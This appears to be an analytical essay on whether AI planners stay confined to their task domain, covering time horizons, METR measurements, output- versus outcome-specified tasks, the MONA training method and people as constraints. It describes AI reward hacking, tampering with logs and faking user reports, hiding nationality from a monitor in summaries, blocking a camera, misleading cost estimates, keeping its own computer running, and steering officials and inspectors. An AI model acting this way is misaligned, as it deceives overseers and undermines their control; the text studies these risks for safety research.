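Near-decomposability suggests that a planner can often do well with a detailed model of its own field and a crude model of the rest. It is weaker evidence that the planner will stay inside its domain. How much the planner could steer with the crude model depends on what the aggregates in it consist of. One laboratory can barely move an average over many independent things, such as the world price of wheat. But in an organisation, what looks like an aggregate from outside may be one person's decision. A laboratory's planner could get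 more money without a detailed model of the finance department if it knows that one manager approves any request below $5,000 without reading it.

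## How a goal's reach widens with its time horizon

A planner's time horizon, meaning how far ahead it considers consequences, can affect whether a boundary around its field holds. A laboratory planner that has to keep some cells alive until this afternoon has little reason to influence the finance department. If it has to keep them alive for ten years, its success also depends on the laboratory's rent being paid, even though the field is still cell biology.

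### The causal footprint

A goal's causal footprint is everything that affects whether the goal is reached, together with everything that pursuing it changes. In a graph with arrows from causes to effects, the inward part of the footprint is everything that has a path of arrows to the goal. The outward part is everything that can be reached by following arrows from the planner's actions, whether or not those effects help the planner.

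The inward part (what affects the planner's success) matters for a knowledge boundary, and the outward part (what the planner can change) matters for an effect boundary. A planner may have reason to steer things that belong to both, which can include a supplier's list of pending orders. A heatwave that strains the power grid is only in the inward part, and the laboratory's rubbish is probably only in the outward part.

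Almost any footprint would include the moon if we took the term literally, so the strength of the influences matters. A culture of human cells shows how they change with the horizon. The cells sit in an incubator at 37°C, in a liquid medium that somebody has to replace every two or three days.

| Horizon | What starts to affect the cells' survival | What keeping them alive starts to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
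| One hour | Temperature, acidity, germs introduced by handling | A little electricity use and waste |
| One month | Power cuts, deliveries of medium and gas, someone to work at weekends | Stocks, orders, colleagues' access to the incubator |
| Ten years | Funding, staff turnover, the lease, discontinued products, laws on human tissue and animal products | Budgets for other projects, hiring, other laboratories' research |

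Most of the factors that can affect a ten-year goal are also present during the first hour, but they are unlikely to affect the outcome that soon. Suppose the laboratory has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing its grant. The chance of losing it in a given hour is about 1 in 83,000, which the planner can ignore. Over a month the chance is 0.9 per cent, and over ten years it is 65 per cent.

Some long-term factors are far from cell biology. Many growth media contain serum from the blood of unborn calves, so the supply depends on slaughterhouses and on import rules about cattle disease. The planner may not need much detail about these factors, since Simon expected distant parts of a system to matter in the long run only in aggregate. A forecast of serum prices might be enough.

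The planner can also reduce the number of things the project depends on. Cells frozen in liquid nitrogen keep for decades without feeding, and a second set in another city protects against a fire in the first building. The project then depends on two storage contracts and a regular supply of nitrogen instead of weekly deliveries and weekend staff. A long horizon therefore doesn't always mean a long list of dependencies, although the project still needs funding for storage.

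Shortening the horizon does less to limit the outward part. A planner that only needs the cells to look healthy at the end of the day could add antibiotics, which can hide a low-level infection. The infection might then ruin a colleague's experiment next month. That damage comes after the planner's deadline, so the planner has no reason to seek or prevent it.

### When influence fades and when it grows

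The earlier rough model, in which each link passes on a fraction *r* of the influence, can show when looking further ahead matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each factor depends on three others. The total influence of the factors *n* links away is then (3*r*)ⁿ times that of changing the goal's own state directly.

| Links away | Number of factors | Total influence if *r* = 0.2 | Total influence if *r* = 0.4 |
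| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.08 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.006 | 6.2 |

If influence takes a month to cross each link, a planner with a five-month horizon has to consider five links. At 0.2 per link, those five links contain 92 per cent of the total influence over an unlimited horizon, so looking further ahead adds little. At 0.4, they contain only 29 per cent of the influence within ten links. The worst-case bounds for approximate abstractions also weakened quickly as the horizon lengthened.

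But these totals assume that all the factors push in the same direction. At 0.4 per link, each of the 243 factors five links away has an influence of only about 0.01. If they vary independently, they mostly cancel out, and their typical combined effect is about 0.16 instead of 2.5. An event like a recession could push most of them the same way. A planner could also try to align them, but it would have to control many factors that each have little influence.

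The strength of a link can change with the horizon. A strike at the company that makes the medium doesn't affect the laboratory for the first hour, because there are bottles in the fridge. After a month the fridge may be empty. But over ten years the laboratory can find another supplier, so a single strike may matter less again. Funding is harder to replace, and it is more likely to fail at some point over a longer horizon.

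### Persistence and obstacles

The footprint describes what a planner's success depends on, but not how the planner will behave. Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues that distant targets require persistence, which he calls "wanting" regardless of what is happening inside the system. He argues that AI's weakness at long tasks and its apparent lack of desires are more or less the same fact. We wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

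Long tasks might need this kind of persistence because the risk of failure accumulates. Suppose the cell culture meets one potentially fatal obstacle a month. A planner that overcomes 90 per cent of them will usually get through the month, but its chance of getting through ten years is about 3 in a million. With 99 per cent the chance is 30 per cent, and with 99.9 per cent it is 89 per cent. If the obstacles are varied, a list of prepared responses probably won't achieve a success rate that high.

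Soares gave another reason in an earlier comment, which a reader quoted in the discussion of the post. Someone who plans a series of experiments can't write out the whole plan beforehand, because each result changes what to do next. With three possible results per experiment, a plan for 20 experiments has about 3.5 billion branches. Keeping a reasoner running to respond to each result is far easier.

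If the goal is to keep cells in an incubator alive for an hour, nearly all the obstacles are inside the incubator. Over ten years, the obstacles may include a laboratory head who wants to end the project. A persistent planner with the longer goal could therefore have a reason to influence her.

Soares adds that the persistent behaviour needn't be directed at the target used in training, though he admits he gives even less argument for this. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans ended up wanting good meals and friends who admired them, and they later invented birth control. If he is right, training a system on purely biological targets doesn't guarantee that its goals will be confined to biology.

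Commenters on the post disagreed mainly about what "wanting" involves. One replied that a system might be very good at working out which action would achieve X without wanting X in any worrying sense. It would work out how to achieve Y just as readily if someone asked. The commenter argued that AI risk arguments depend on people being unable to control what the AI wants, and that this inability doesn't follow from the AI's skill at long tasks.

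Another commenter observed that corporations pursue long-term goals even though many of the people in them don't. An AI system could be similar, with human-written software tracking the long-term target and a language model handling each step. A defender of Soares replied that the combined system would still want something in Soares's sense, and that whether people could see and control what it wanted was a separate question.

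This answer seems right, but it makes the conclusion weaker than Soares suggests. The combined system has the wide reach of the long-term goal, and it may well find ways around obstacles outside the laboratory. Whether it resists the laboratory head depends on whether it treats her instructions as obstacles or as part of its task. A later review of Soares's post similarly argues that an AI could want both to achieve a long-term goal and to act with integrity, and that the desire for integrity could prevail when the two conflict.

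One reader also doubted that the argument extends from planning to design, since a long task may involve few outside events. Responding to surprises is central to running a laboratory for a decade, but a person can work on a difficult design for months with little interference.

### Whether long plans are worth making

In their Windows on Theory essay, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that long-range planning is much of an advantage. They argue that the world is so unpredictable that extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer, and that systems with short-term goals can do most useful work. If they are right, a long-term AI planner would have little advantage over people who set the strategy themselves and use short-term AI systems to carry it out.

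In chaotic systems, more precise measurement can bring diminishing returns. If a small error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, and measuring them a million times more precisely extends it by about 20. If the politics of research funding is similarly chaotic, even a vastly more intelligent planner might not be able to predict it much further ahead than a good laboratory manager can.

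A critic commenting on the essay replied that this kind of argument applies to systems that stay within fixed limits, as the weather does. Resources and technology can keep growing for a long time, so a planner can build up an advantage without forecasting every event. This is a strong reply because preparing for the unexpected often doesn't require predicting it. A laboratory that can't tell whether the next problem will be a strike, a flood or a new law can still save money and make influential friends. In this respect, unpredictability could widen a planner's reach, since money and influence help with almost any surprise.

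Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish data showing that chief executives of large companies have only moderately above-average cognitive ability, which suggests that power doesn't come mainly from intelligence. Readers objected that a test score may miss the abilities that matter, such as charisma or business sense. One doubted the data because the Swedish executives apparently scored lower than an estimate for 12.9 million American managers. Others cited research showing that some chief executives consistently get better results than their peers. The data therefore seem to be weak evidence about a planner with abilities well beyond the human range.

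The essay's claim about short-term systems is more relevant to boundaries. A laboratory could divide a ten-year project into about 87,600 hourly requests, each asking an AI what the cells need now. Each request would have a small inward footprint, and people would look after the grant and the lease. The whole project would depend on as much as before, but the AI would have less reason to think about most of it. This works only if people can tell what to ask for each hour, and if training with short horizons produces short-term goals, which critics of the essay disputed.

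### What METR's time horizons measure

Developers are building systems that can do longer tasks, and the best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI. METR also calls its measure a time horizon, but uses the term differently. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for each AI system that predicts its chance of success from that time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is one half.

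The metric doesn't measure how long an AI can work by itself, how far ahead it plans, or how far a task's effects reach. A person can spend one minute writing an email that starts a ten-year lawsuit, or a week on a proof that affects nobody.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put the horizon of models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The latest figures come from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months.

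The highest of these figures are uncertain. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. That collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured how long people took on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. The November update includes much longer tasks, which should help, but their human times also seem to be mostly estimates.

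Human time may not be a uniform scale of difficulty either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AIs than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

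The selection of tasks matters more to the question of boundaries than these uncertainties do. The tasks behind METR's earlier figures are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR designed them to be "self-contained and well-specified", with results that a computer can check. The people who attempted them for comparison generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI. Someone who already knew a project well would often need less time, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours' work by a new employee or a freelance contractor.

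METR also requires that a long task be hard to split up. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem. An AI that succeeds at such a task has some of the persistence that Soares describes, but the obstacles are all in the code. The results are therefore evidence that an AI can do long, difficult work that depends little on anything outside the task. Because METR chose tasks of that kind, the results are poor evidence that an AI could do long, difficult work in a hospital.

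AI systems do worse on less tidy tasks. METR's November update includes open-ended tasks, such as designing new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It adds that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

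In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI and finds much shorter time horizons than forecasts based on METR's results would suggest. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80 per cent success rate also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts predicted.

The systems may fail at real work partly because they don't model enough of the world around it, though designing an evaluation doesn't obviously depend on more outside factors than writing a large program does. A simpler possibility is that developers find it easier to train AI on work that a computer can check. Newsroom America notes that this kind of training has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Keeping cells alive for ten years, for example, is easy to define but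 takes ten years to confirm.

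## Tasks defined by an output and tasks defined by an outcome

A computer can check a formal proof quickly because everything that makes the proof correct is in the proof itself. Producing a proof is an output-specified task, meaning a judge needs only the output to decide whether the task succeeded. Keeping cells alive for ten years is an outcome-specified task, because success depends on what happens in the world after the output is produced.

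An output-specified task is scored by *U*(*y*), where *y* is the output, while an outcome-specified task is scored by *U*(*y*, *w*′), where *w*′ is the later state of the outside world. Events in the outside world can't change *U*(*y*), so an output-specified task gives a planner no incentive to influence them, whereas a chess player can have an incentive to bribe the referee.

| Task | What decides success | Kind |
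| --- | --- | --- |
| A formal proof | Fixed rules applied to each line | Output |
| A protein's structure | Comparison with a structure that a laboratory has measured | Output |
| A patch that passes tests | The tests, run on the patch | Output, though working software is an outcome |
| A rocket design | Calculations from the drawings, or a flight | Either |
| A cured patient | The patient's health months or years later | Outcome |

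The protein example fits the definition only loosely, because the judge also needs the measured structure. But the protein had that structure before the planner started, and no prediction can change it. The test for a goal boundary is whether success depends on anything that a different output could change.

Whether a task is defined by an output or an outcome has little to do with its difficulty. Proving Fermat's Last Theorem is defined by an output, the proof, and took mathematicians more than 350 years, while giving someone an aspirin for a headache is easy but defined by an outcome.

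### Two ways to read a request for a rocket

"Design a fusion rocket" could be a request for drawings that meet a specification, or a request for whatever document is most likely to lead to a working rocket. Suppose a planner can produce three documents, with these invented figures:

| Document | Simulated performance | Chance that someone builds it | Performance × chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
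| Best engine, unfamiliar alloy | 95 | 20% | 19 |
| Slightly worse engine, ordinary steel | 90 | 50% | 45 |
| Best engine, with a misleadingly low cost estimate | 95 | 60% | 57 |

A planner scored on simulated performance picks the best engine and gains nothing by misleading anyone about its cost. If the planner is scored on whether a good rocket gets built, a document that misleads people about the engine's cost scores higher than an accurate one. The customer may have worded the request the same way in both cases, and most customers do want a rocket that flies.

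### The argument that hard science needs outcomes

In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI*, Gillen and Barnett (2024) argue that the most valuable scientific work has to be outcome-specified. For projects on the scale of curing cancer or building the first atomic bomb, they say, people can describe the result they want, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed, but can't list the steps that lead to it.

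No one can list in advance all the obstacles in a project like building a fusion rocket. The designer may have to test a supplier's steel, then renegotiate or find another supplier if it is bad. As in Soares's argument about long tasks, prepared responses won't cover every obstacle, so the AI has to keep a representation of the desired outcome and work out what to do when a new obstacle appears. Gillen and Barnett conclude that an AI capable of such projects will behave roughly as a consequentialist in the sense introduced earlier. They allow that it may also obey constraints, so it needn't pursue the outcome by any means necessary.

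Gillen and Barnett's argument is good evidence that hard science requires persistence, but they use "outcome-oriented" both for tasks where nobody knows the steps and for goals about the future state of the world. Their list of comparable projects includes proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, learned that it had a serious gap, and took about a year to repair it with Richard Taylor's help. The gap was the kind of new obstacle Gillen and Barnett describe, but both the gap and its solution were entirely mathematical. A planner that keeps working towards a proof through many such setbacks still has no reason to steer anything outside mathematics.

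Gillen later restated the argument more briefly in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, writing that a usefully superhuman system must have some model of why its actions lead to the intended outcome, and must choose them for that reason, because otherwise it could not handle new obstacles. This version is easier to accept, but it leaves open whether the outcome is a cured patient or a finished proof.

### The commenter's reply

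A reader posting as "simon" objected in the comments that scientific research is more like chess than Gillen and Barnett think. A program can choose very strong chess moves without trying to avoid being turned off, as long as it optimises only within the game. Similarly, developers could select an AI's outputs for their scientific value without assessing how people will use them or what else they will change.

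Gillen accepted this for chess and formal theorem-proving, where people can write down what a solution looks like. He replied that for a type of cancer, the designers only know how to define success through future facts, such as the patient being alive and healthy. He didn't rule out another definition, but he expected it to be relatively complicated.

The commenter also argued that if a problem doesn't depend on the output's real effects, an AI can solve it more simply by ignoring those effects. Gillen doubted that saving computation would matter much. He thought an AI's usefulness depends mainly on how well it copes with obstacles it hasn't seen before.

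Gillen seems right about the cure as a whole. But a cancer project also contains many tasks defined by an output, such as predicting a protein's structure or finding the simplest theory that fits some data. People could give those to an AI and deal with the hospitals themselves. Another reader asked whether the argument assumes that the AI will also handle purchasing and other outside business. The reply was that it doesn't, but that economic pressure to widen the AI's role adds to the risk.

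### Planning for a hypothetical world

One case discussed in the exchange falls between the two kinds of task. A planner could optimise a design for its consequences in a hypothetical world specified by the planner's designers, without considering the design's effects in the real one. The commenter more or less endorsed this for engineering. Gillen described such a planner as a consequentialist "a little detached from reality", since it can't learn anything or consider an obstacle that its designers left out.

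Designers can make the hypothetical world more realistic to get more useful designs. For the rocket, this might go as follows:

| Added to the hypothetical world | What the planner has reason to do | Likely result with real people and materials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physics and ideal materials only | Use the thinnest walls that hold | The steel cracks |
| Steel that varies between batches | Use thicker walls | The engine is more likely to work |
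| Suppliers with delivery times | Choose common alloys | The engineers get their parts sooner |
| Engineers who misread drawings | Label everything clearly | The engineers make fewer mistakes |
| Officials who can cancel the project | Word the report so that officials approve it | The wording may persuade real officials too |

At every stage, the score depends only on the hypothetical world. The planner gains nothing if real officials approve the rocket, so it has no reason to influence them, and the goal boundary holds. The effect boundary fails in the last row, because a sentence that influences an accurate model of an official will probably also influence the official who reads it. The commenter similarly warned that it might be unwise to include detailed political risks when simulating the construction of a fusion reactor.

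The hypothetical world could also come to include a computer running the planner's own program, and a good plan for that world might then involve keeping the computer switched on. This does no harm while people treat the plan as a document. But if they give the planner robots and a network connection and let it carry out its plans, the distinction between the hypothetical world and the real one no longer protects anyone, because the planner will do in the real world whatever would have worked in the model.

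Leaving the officials out avoids these problems, but it produces designs that fail on whatever the model omits. People can compensate by testing designs and revising the specification. Engineers build a prototype, discover that the steel cracks, add cracking to the specification and ask for another design. The engineers respond to the real world, and the planner only receives a revised problem. This process still favors designs that merely look successful, but choosing among a few dozen prototypes selects for them much more weakly than training a planner on millions of attempts.

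### Feedback on process and feedback on results

Training can turn a task defined by an output into one defined by an outcome, even if the request stays the same. If developers reward an AI whenever somebody builds a rocket it designed, the AI still only writes documents, but training now favours whatever documents get rockets built. One remedy is to keep the output's later effects out of the training signal, which LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* calls "consequence-invariance".

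In 2022, Ought, a research organisation that builds AI tools for reasoning, proposed the broader remedy of supervising how a system reaches an answer instead of supervising the results. Before the James Webb Space Telescope launched, engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. Similarly, an AI business adviser could learn from whether its recommendations look good to a well-equipped supervisor beforehand, rather than from the profits that follow.

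Ought gives two reasons against training AI systems on results. Results are unavailable for many important tasks, such as forecasting a vaccine's effects over decades. And a system trained on results will eventually learn to game the measurements if that is easier than doing the job well.

To supervise a long task in this way, people have to divide it into short ones that make sense separately. Gillen and Barnett doubt that this is possible for hard science. They imagine an AI assistant that does four hours' worth of human work per request and makes a researcher 30 times as productive. In a 12-hour day, the researcher would need 360 hours of work from it, or 90 requests. That leaves eight minutes per request, which is too short to understand each result. The first four hours of work on a 12-hour mathematical proof may also not make sense by themselves. The assistant would have to spend its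 time catching up unless it remembered earlier requests, and then it could plan beyond the four hours.

Feedback on results is also very useful, as AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a comment on Barak and Edelman's essay about short-term and long-term systems. For example, running the software an AI writes is an extremely helpful way to evaluate it. Running it becomes more important as the AI improves, because people are less able to judge the AI's decisions by reading them.

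Christiano then described how this could give a short-term system long-term goals. An AI rewarded for good results may learn to write code that hides faults, tampers with logs or fakes user reports. Its owners discover some of this months later by talking to users, and they train the AI against those examples. That training might teach it not to tamper, or it might favour an AI that looks further ahead and tampers only where nobody will ever find out. Even if only 5 per cent of systems started with long-term goals, they could be the ones that survive, because the rest would keep taking short-term opportunities and getting caught.

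He offered a "wild" guess of 40 per cent that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time. Edelman replied that this scenario requires businesses to ignore the problem it describes. He compared a tampering AI to a dishonest employee, whose employer suffers much of the harm and has good reason to prevent it. This argument probably holds for tampering that eventually shows up in the accounts. It is less reassuring about tampering that is never discovered, which is the kind the later training would select for.

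Ought also expected strong pressure to train systems on overall results, since this nearly always improves whichever result the developers measure. It hoped that a process-based system could resist this pressure by rejecting changes that made its parts harder to understand. A commenter on Ought's post asked why the people running such a system would let it reject changes that would improve results. In 2022, Ought wrote that process-based systems were still ahead, because most software used little machine learning, but much of the later progress in coding and mathematics has come from training on results.

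### Looking one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way to get long-term usefulness from an AI without training it on long-term results. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it, adds up all the rewards that follow an action:

*r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ*r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ²*r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

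An action can therefore earn credit for making a later reward easier to get. MONA removes that credit and works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action *a* in state *s*.
2. The environment gives an immediate reward, *r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*).
3. An overseer, who doesn't see what happens next, adds an approval score, *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*), for how useful the action seems for the rest of the task.
4. Training favours actions with a high total *r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ and ignores every later reward.

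Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent "multi-step reward hacking", where an agent gets a high reward through a series of actions that its designers wouldn't want. In one experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned up to 1 point for tests that were valid and correct, and up to 1 for code that passed. The reward didn't depend on whether the tests covered the whole problem.

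Suppose a model earns 1 point for writing either easy or thorough tests, and its code then scores 1 on the easy tests or 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training compares totals of 2 and 1.6, so it favours easy tests. MONA compares 1 with 1 when the model is choosing its tests, so it does not favour easy ones. The experimental results, from ten runs of each method, were consistent with this. Ordinary training produced higher measured rewards, but the MONA models wrote better code, as judged by separate tests they never saw. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected the training in subtle ways.

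In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten version. In the invented data, cash flow predicted the correct decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary models learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, one model described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but was more doubtful about an otherwise identical English teacher's. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on the applications, these models' performance fell sharply. The MONA models were unaffected and did about as well as possible without using nationality.

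The monitor itself contributed little. The experimenters once reversed its penalty by accident, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary models still hid the information. Farquhar and colleagues think the model probably tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training.

The longest task was a simple game on a grid. An agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. An agent that looks far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both into the hole. The fully short-sighted MONA agent didn't learn to do this. When the approval scores were less accurate, MONA agents had to look somewhat further ahead to finish the task at all, but they still succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reproduces this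 experiment and extends it to learned approval, which is useful because the original experiment calculated its approval scores from a known good strategy that real overseers wouldn't have.

### What the short horizon costs

A MONA agent gets less measured reward than an ordinary one, almost by definition, because it can learn only the long-term strategies whose steps look good to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. If Gillen and Barnett are right that hard science depends on strategies nobody can foresee, this is a considerable limitation. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and present it as preparation for much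 stronger ones.

Overseers could try to recover some of the lost performance by basing approval on better predictions, but this can bring back the cheating. In the loan task, the experimenters calculated approval by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and recording the result. The agent learned to pass the nationality to the copy. A prediction market could fail in a similar way. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and forecast a high score, and the overseer might then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

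Approval could also come from a simulation of the agent completing the task, which is much like planning for a hypothetical world. Farquhar and colleagues say the agent then has no incentive to exploit features of the real environment that the simulator lacks. It can still exploit anything the simulator includes, so a more realistic simulator offers less protection.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A model can still write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers, or tell users what they want to hear. It also doesn't rule out long-term goals that an agent acquired some other way.

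### The grader is part of the world

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. It could therefore gain by convincing the overseer that a bad action is good. Output-specified tasks have the same weakness. The ideal score *U*(*y*) depends only on the output *y*, but the actual score comes from a program, a file of measured structures or an expert who may be tired, so it depends on both *y* and *w*, where *w* includes the grader.

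A planner can sometimes exploit the grader through the output alone. If a proof checker wrongly accepted one false proof in a million, a search through a billion false proofs would find about 1,000 that pass. The planner wouldn't need to know that the checker exists, and it would take no action outside mathematics. Its users would get a false theorem, which would be bad for mathematics, but the planner wouldn't need to seek influence over anyone to produce it.

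A planner has a reason to change the grader by replacing the file of correct answers if it represents the file, can reach it and gets its score from whatever the file contains. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* treats even a cancer cure printed on a piece of paper as a state of the world that an AI might steer towards. Described that way, an output-specified task is an outcome-specified task whose outcome is very close to the planner.

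The closeness still makes a practical difference. A proof checker can be a short program that several groups inspect and run on separate computers, whereas the corresponding precautions for a cancer cure would have to cover hospitals, trial records and regulators. A rocket design falls between the two if its grader is a committee of engineers. The engineers can judge the design from the drawings alone, but learning what impresses them would help a planner get their approval.

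## People and institutions on the path to technical success

A rocket's success depends on the people who request it, pay for it and allow the launch, as well as the engineers who judge its design. More ordinary projects depend on people in the same ways. Suppose a water company asks a planner for a membrane that removes salt from seawater using less electricity, and scores the planner on how many households are drinking the water ten years later. People can still stop the project, however good the membrane is.

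### Where people enter

People set a technical task and supply the money, compute and materials for it. They also approve steps along the way, judge the result and decide whether to use it. At each point, the planner could benefit from predicting what they will do and, separately, from influencing them.

| What people do | What predicting them gains | What influencing them gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
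| Set the task | The planner learns that the company cares more about easy cleaning than about the last few per cent of electricity | The company asks for something easier to deliver |
| Supply money, compute and materials | The planner picks a polymer that the supplier will still make in five years | A bigger budget, more computing time, earlier deliveries |
| Approve steps | The planner runs the tests that health inspectors will want before they ask | The inspectors accept fewer tests |
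| Judge the result | The planner reports the measurements that the company's engineers trust | The engineers overlook a weakness |
| Decide whether to use it | The planner avoids a material that frightens residents | Residents accept the material |

A planner that predicts these people can change the membrane to suit them. If it can also influence them, it may not need to change the membrane. Some influence would be welcome, such as explaining clearly to residents why the water is safe. But a score that counts households doesn't distinguish a clear explanation from a misleading one, unless residents find out they were misled and stop drinking the water.

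People's decisions can greatly affect whether the project succeeds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the membrane has a 90 per cent chance of working and that each of the four decisions after the company sets the task has an 80 per cent chance of being favourable. If these chances are independent, the project has a 37 per cent chance of success (0.9 × 0.8⁴). A perfect membrane would raise this only to 41 per cent. Raising the chance of each favourable decision to 90 per cent instead would raise it to 59 per cent.

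These numbers can be read as showing that people limit the project, because even perfect chemistry can't get it past 41 per cent. They could also mean that a capable planner has most to gain from steering people.

### People as a brake

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if the technology improves quickly. They distinguish invention (new AI methods, such as large language models) from innovation (products that use those methods). Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads. Narayanan illustrates these four stages in slides of the same title for a World Bank conference. His examples are, in order, a language model, an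 AI code editor, individuals who create simple apps using AI, and "extreme personalization".

Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power barely raised measured productivity. Factories gained little until their owners rearranged them around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently. AI can run into similar limits when it has to learn from the world. Self-driving cars improved through a loop of practice and correction like AlphaZero's, but they took over two decades, compared with AlphaZero's few hours, because safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the last.

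Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can prevent this from giving AI systems dangerous amounts of power. In response to the thought experiment about an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips, they argue that such a system would have to do well at less important decisions before anyone let it make important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

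Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) have since restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They say that many of the limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the mid-twentieth century despite the enormous cost of not modernising. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

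Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a more optimistic account of the same limits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks how much being smarter helps with a given task. An air force that is out of planes gains little by hiring pilots, and extra intelligence may similarly add little when something else is scarce. The other limiting factors he lists are the speed of the outside world, data, the unpredictability of some systems, physical laws and "constraints from humans". These human constraints include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments, and he thinks regulation or misplaced fears have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.

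Amodei expects these limits to matter less over time, as intelligence "increasingly routes around" them. For example, AI might help improve the clinical trial system or create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. He adds that it should do this within ethical limits, and he assumes that the AI is aligned, so it wouldn't want to break laws or harm people. In his account, then, human constraints hold partly because the AI respects them. They might be much less effective against an AI that didn't, a case Amodei leaves for discussions of risk.

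### People as something to influence

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei takes up the case he had left aside. He describes a version of the argument that some strategies help with almost any goal. In this version, an AI trained on many goals, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug, learns that gaining power helps with all of them, then seeks it in the real world at people's expense.

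Amodei thinks the argument mistakes a vague story about incentives for proof. In his experience, AI models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from, rather than single-mindedly pursuing a narrow goal. Developers can also train them in how to do a task, so they needn't work out the means from the goal alone. He takes seriously a more moderate version of the argument, in which models develop strange behaviours for many reasons and some of these behaviours will be coherent, persistent and destructive.

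The membrane planner could have a reason to influence people without any general tendency to seek power, because its score depends on them. To act on that reason, it needs only a way to reach them and some idea of how they will react. It could persuade the inspectors that a long test is unnecessary, or avoid them by recommending a town with looser rules. It could also offer the polymer supplier a longer contract in return for earlier deliveries. Human project managers do all of these things, often harmlessly.

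The planner has more reason to influence people whose decisions it can easily change. If the law requires a year of testing and nobody can waive it, the planner may have to wait. If one inspector can waive the test, she may be the most valuable person in the project to persuade, though she can still hold up a planner that has no way to influence her.

On both views, technical success depends on people, but the views differ on what a capable planner will do about that. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to notice bad behaviour early and stop it. This is convincing for the robot that steals paperclips, because theft is easy to recognise, but less so for a planner that is slightly too good at winning approval, because winning approval looks like success to the company. Early trials might even favour such a planner.

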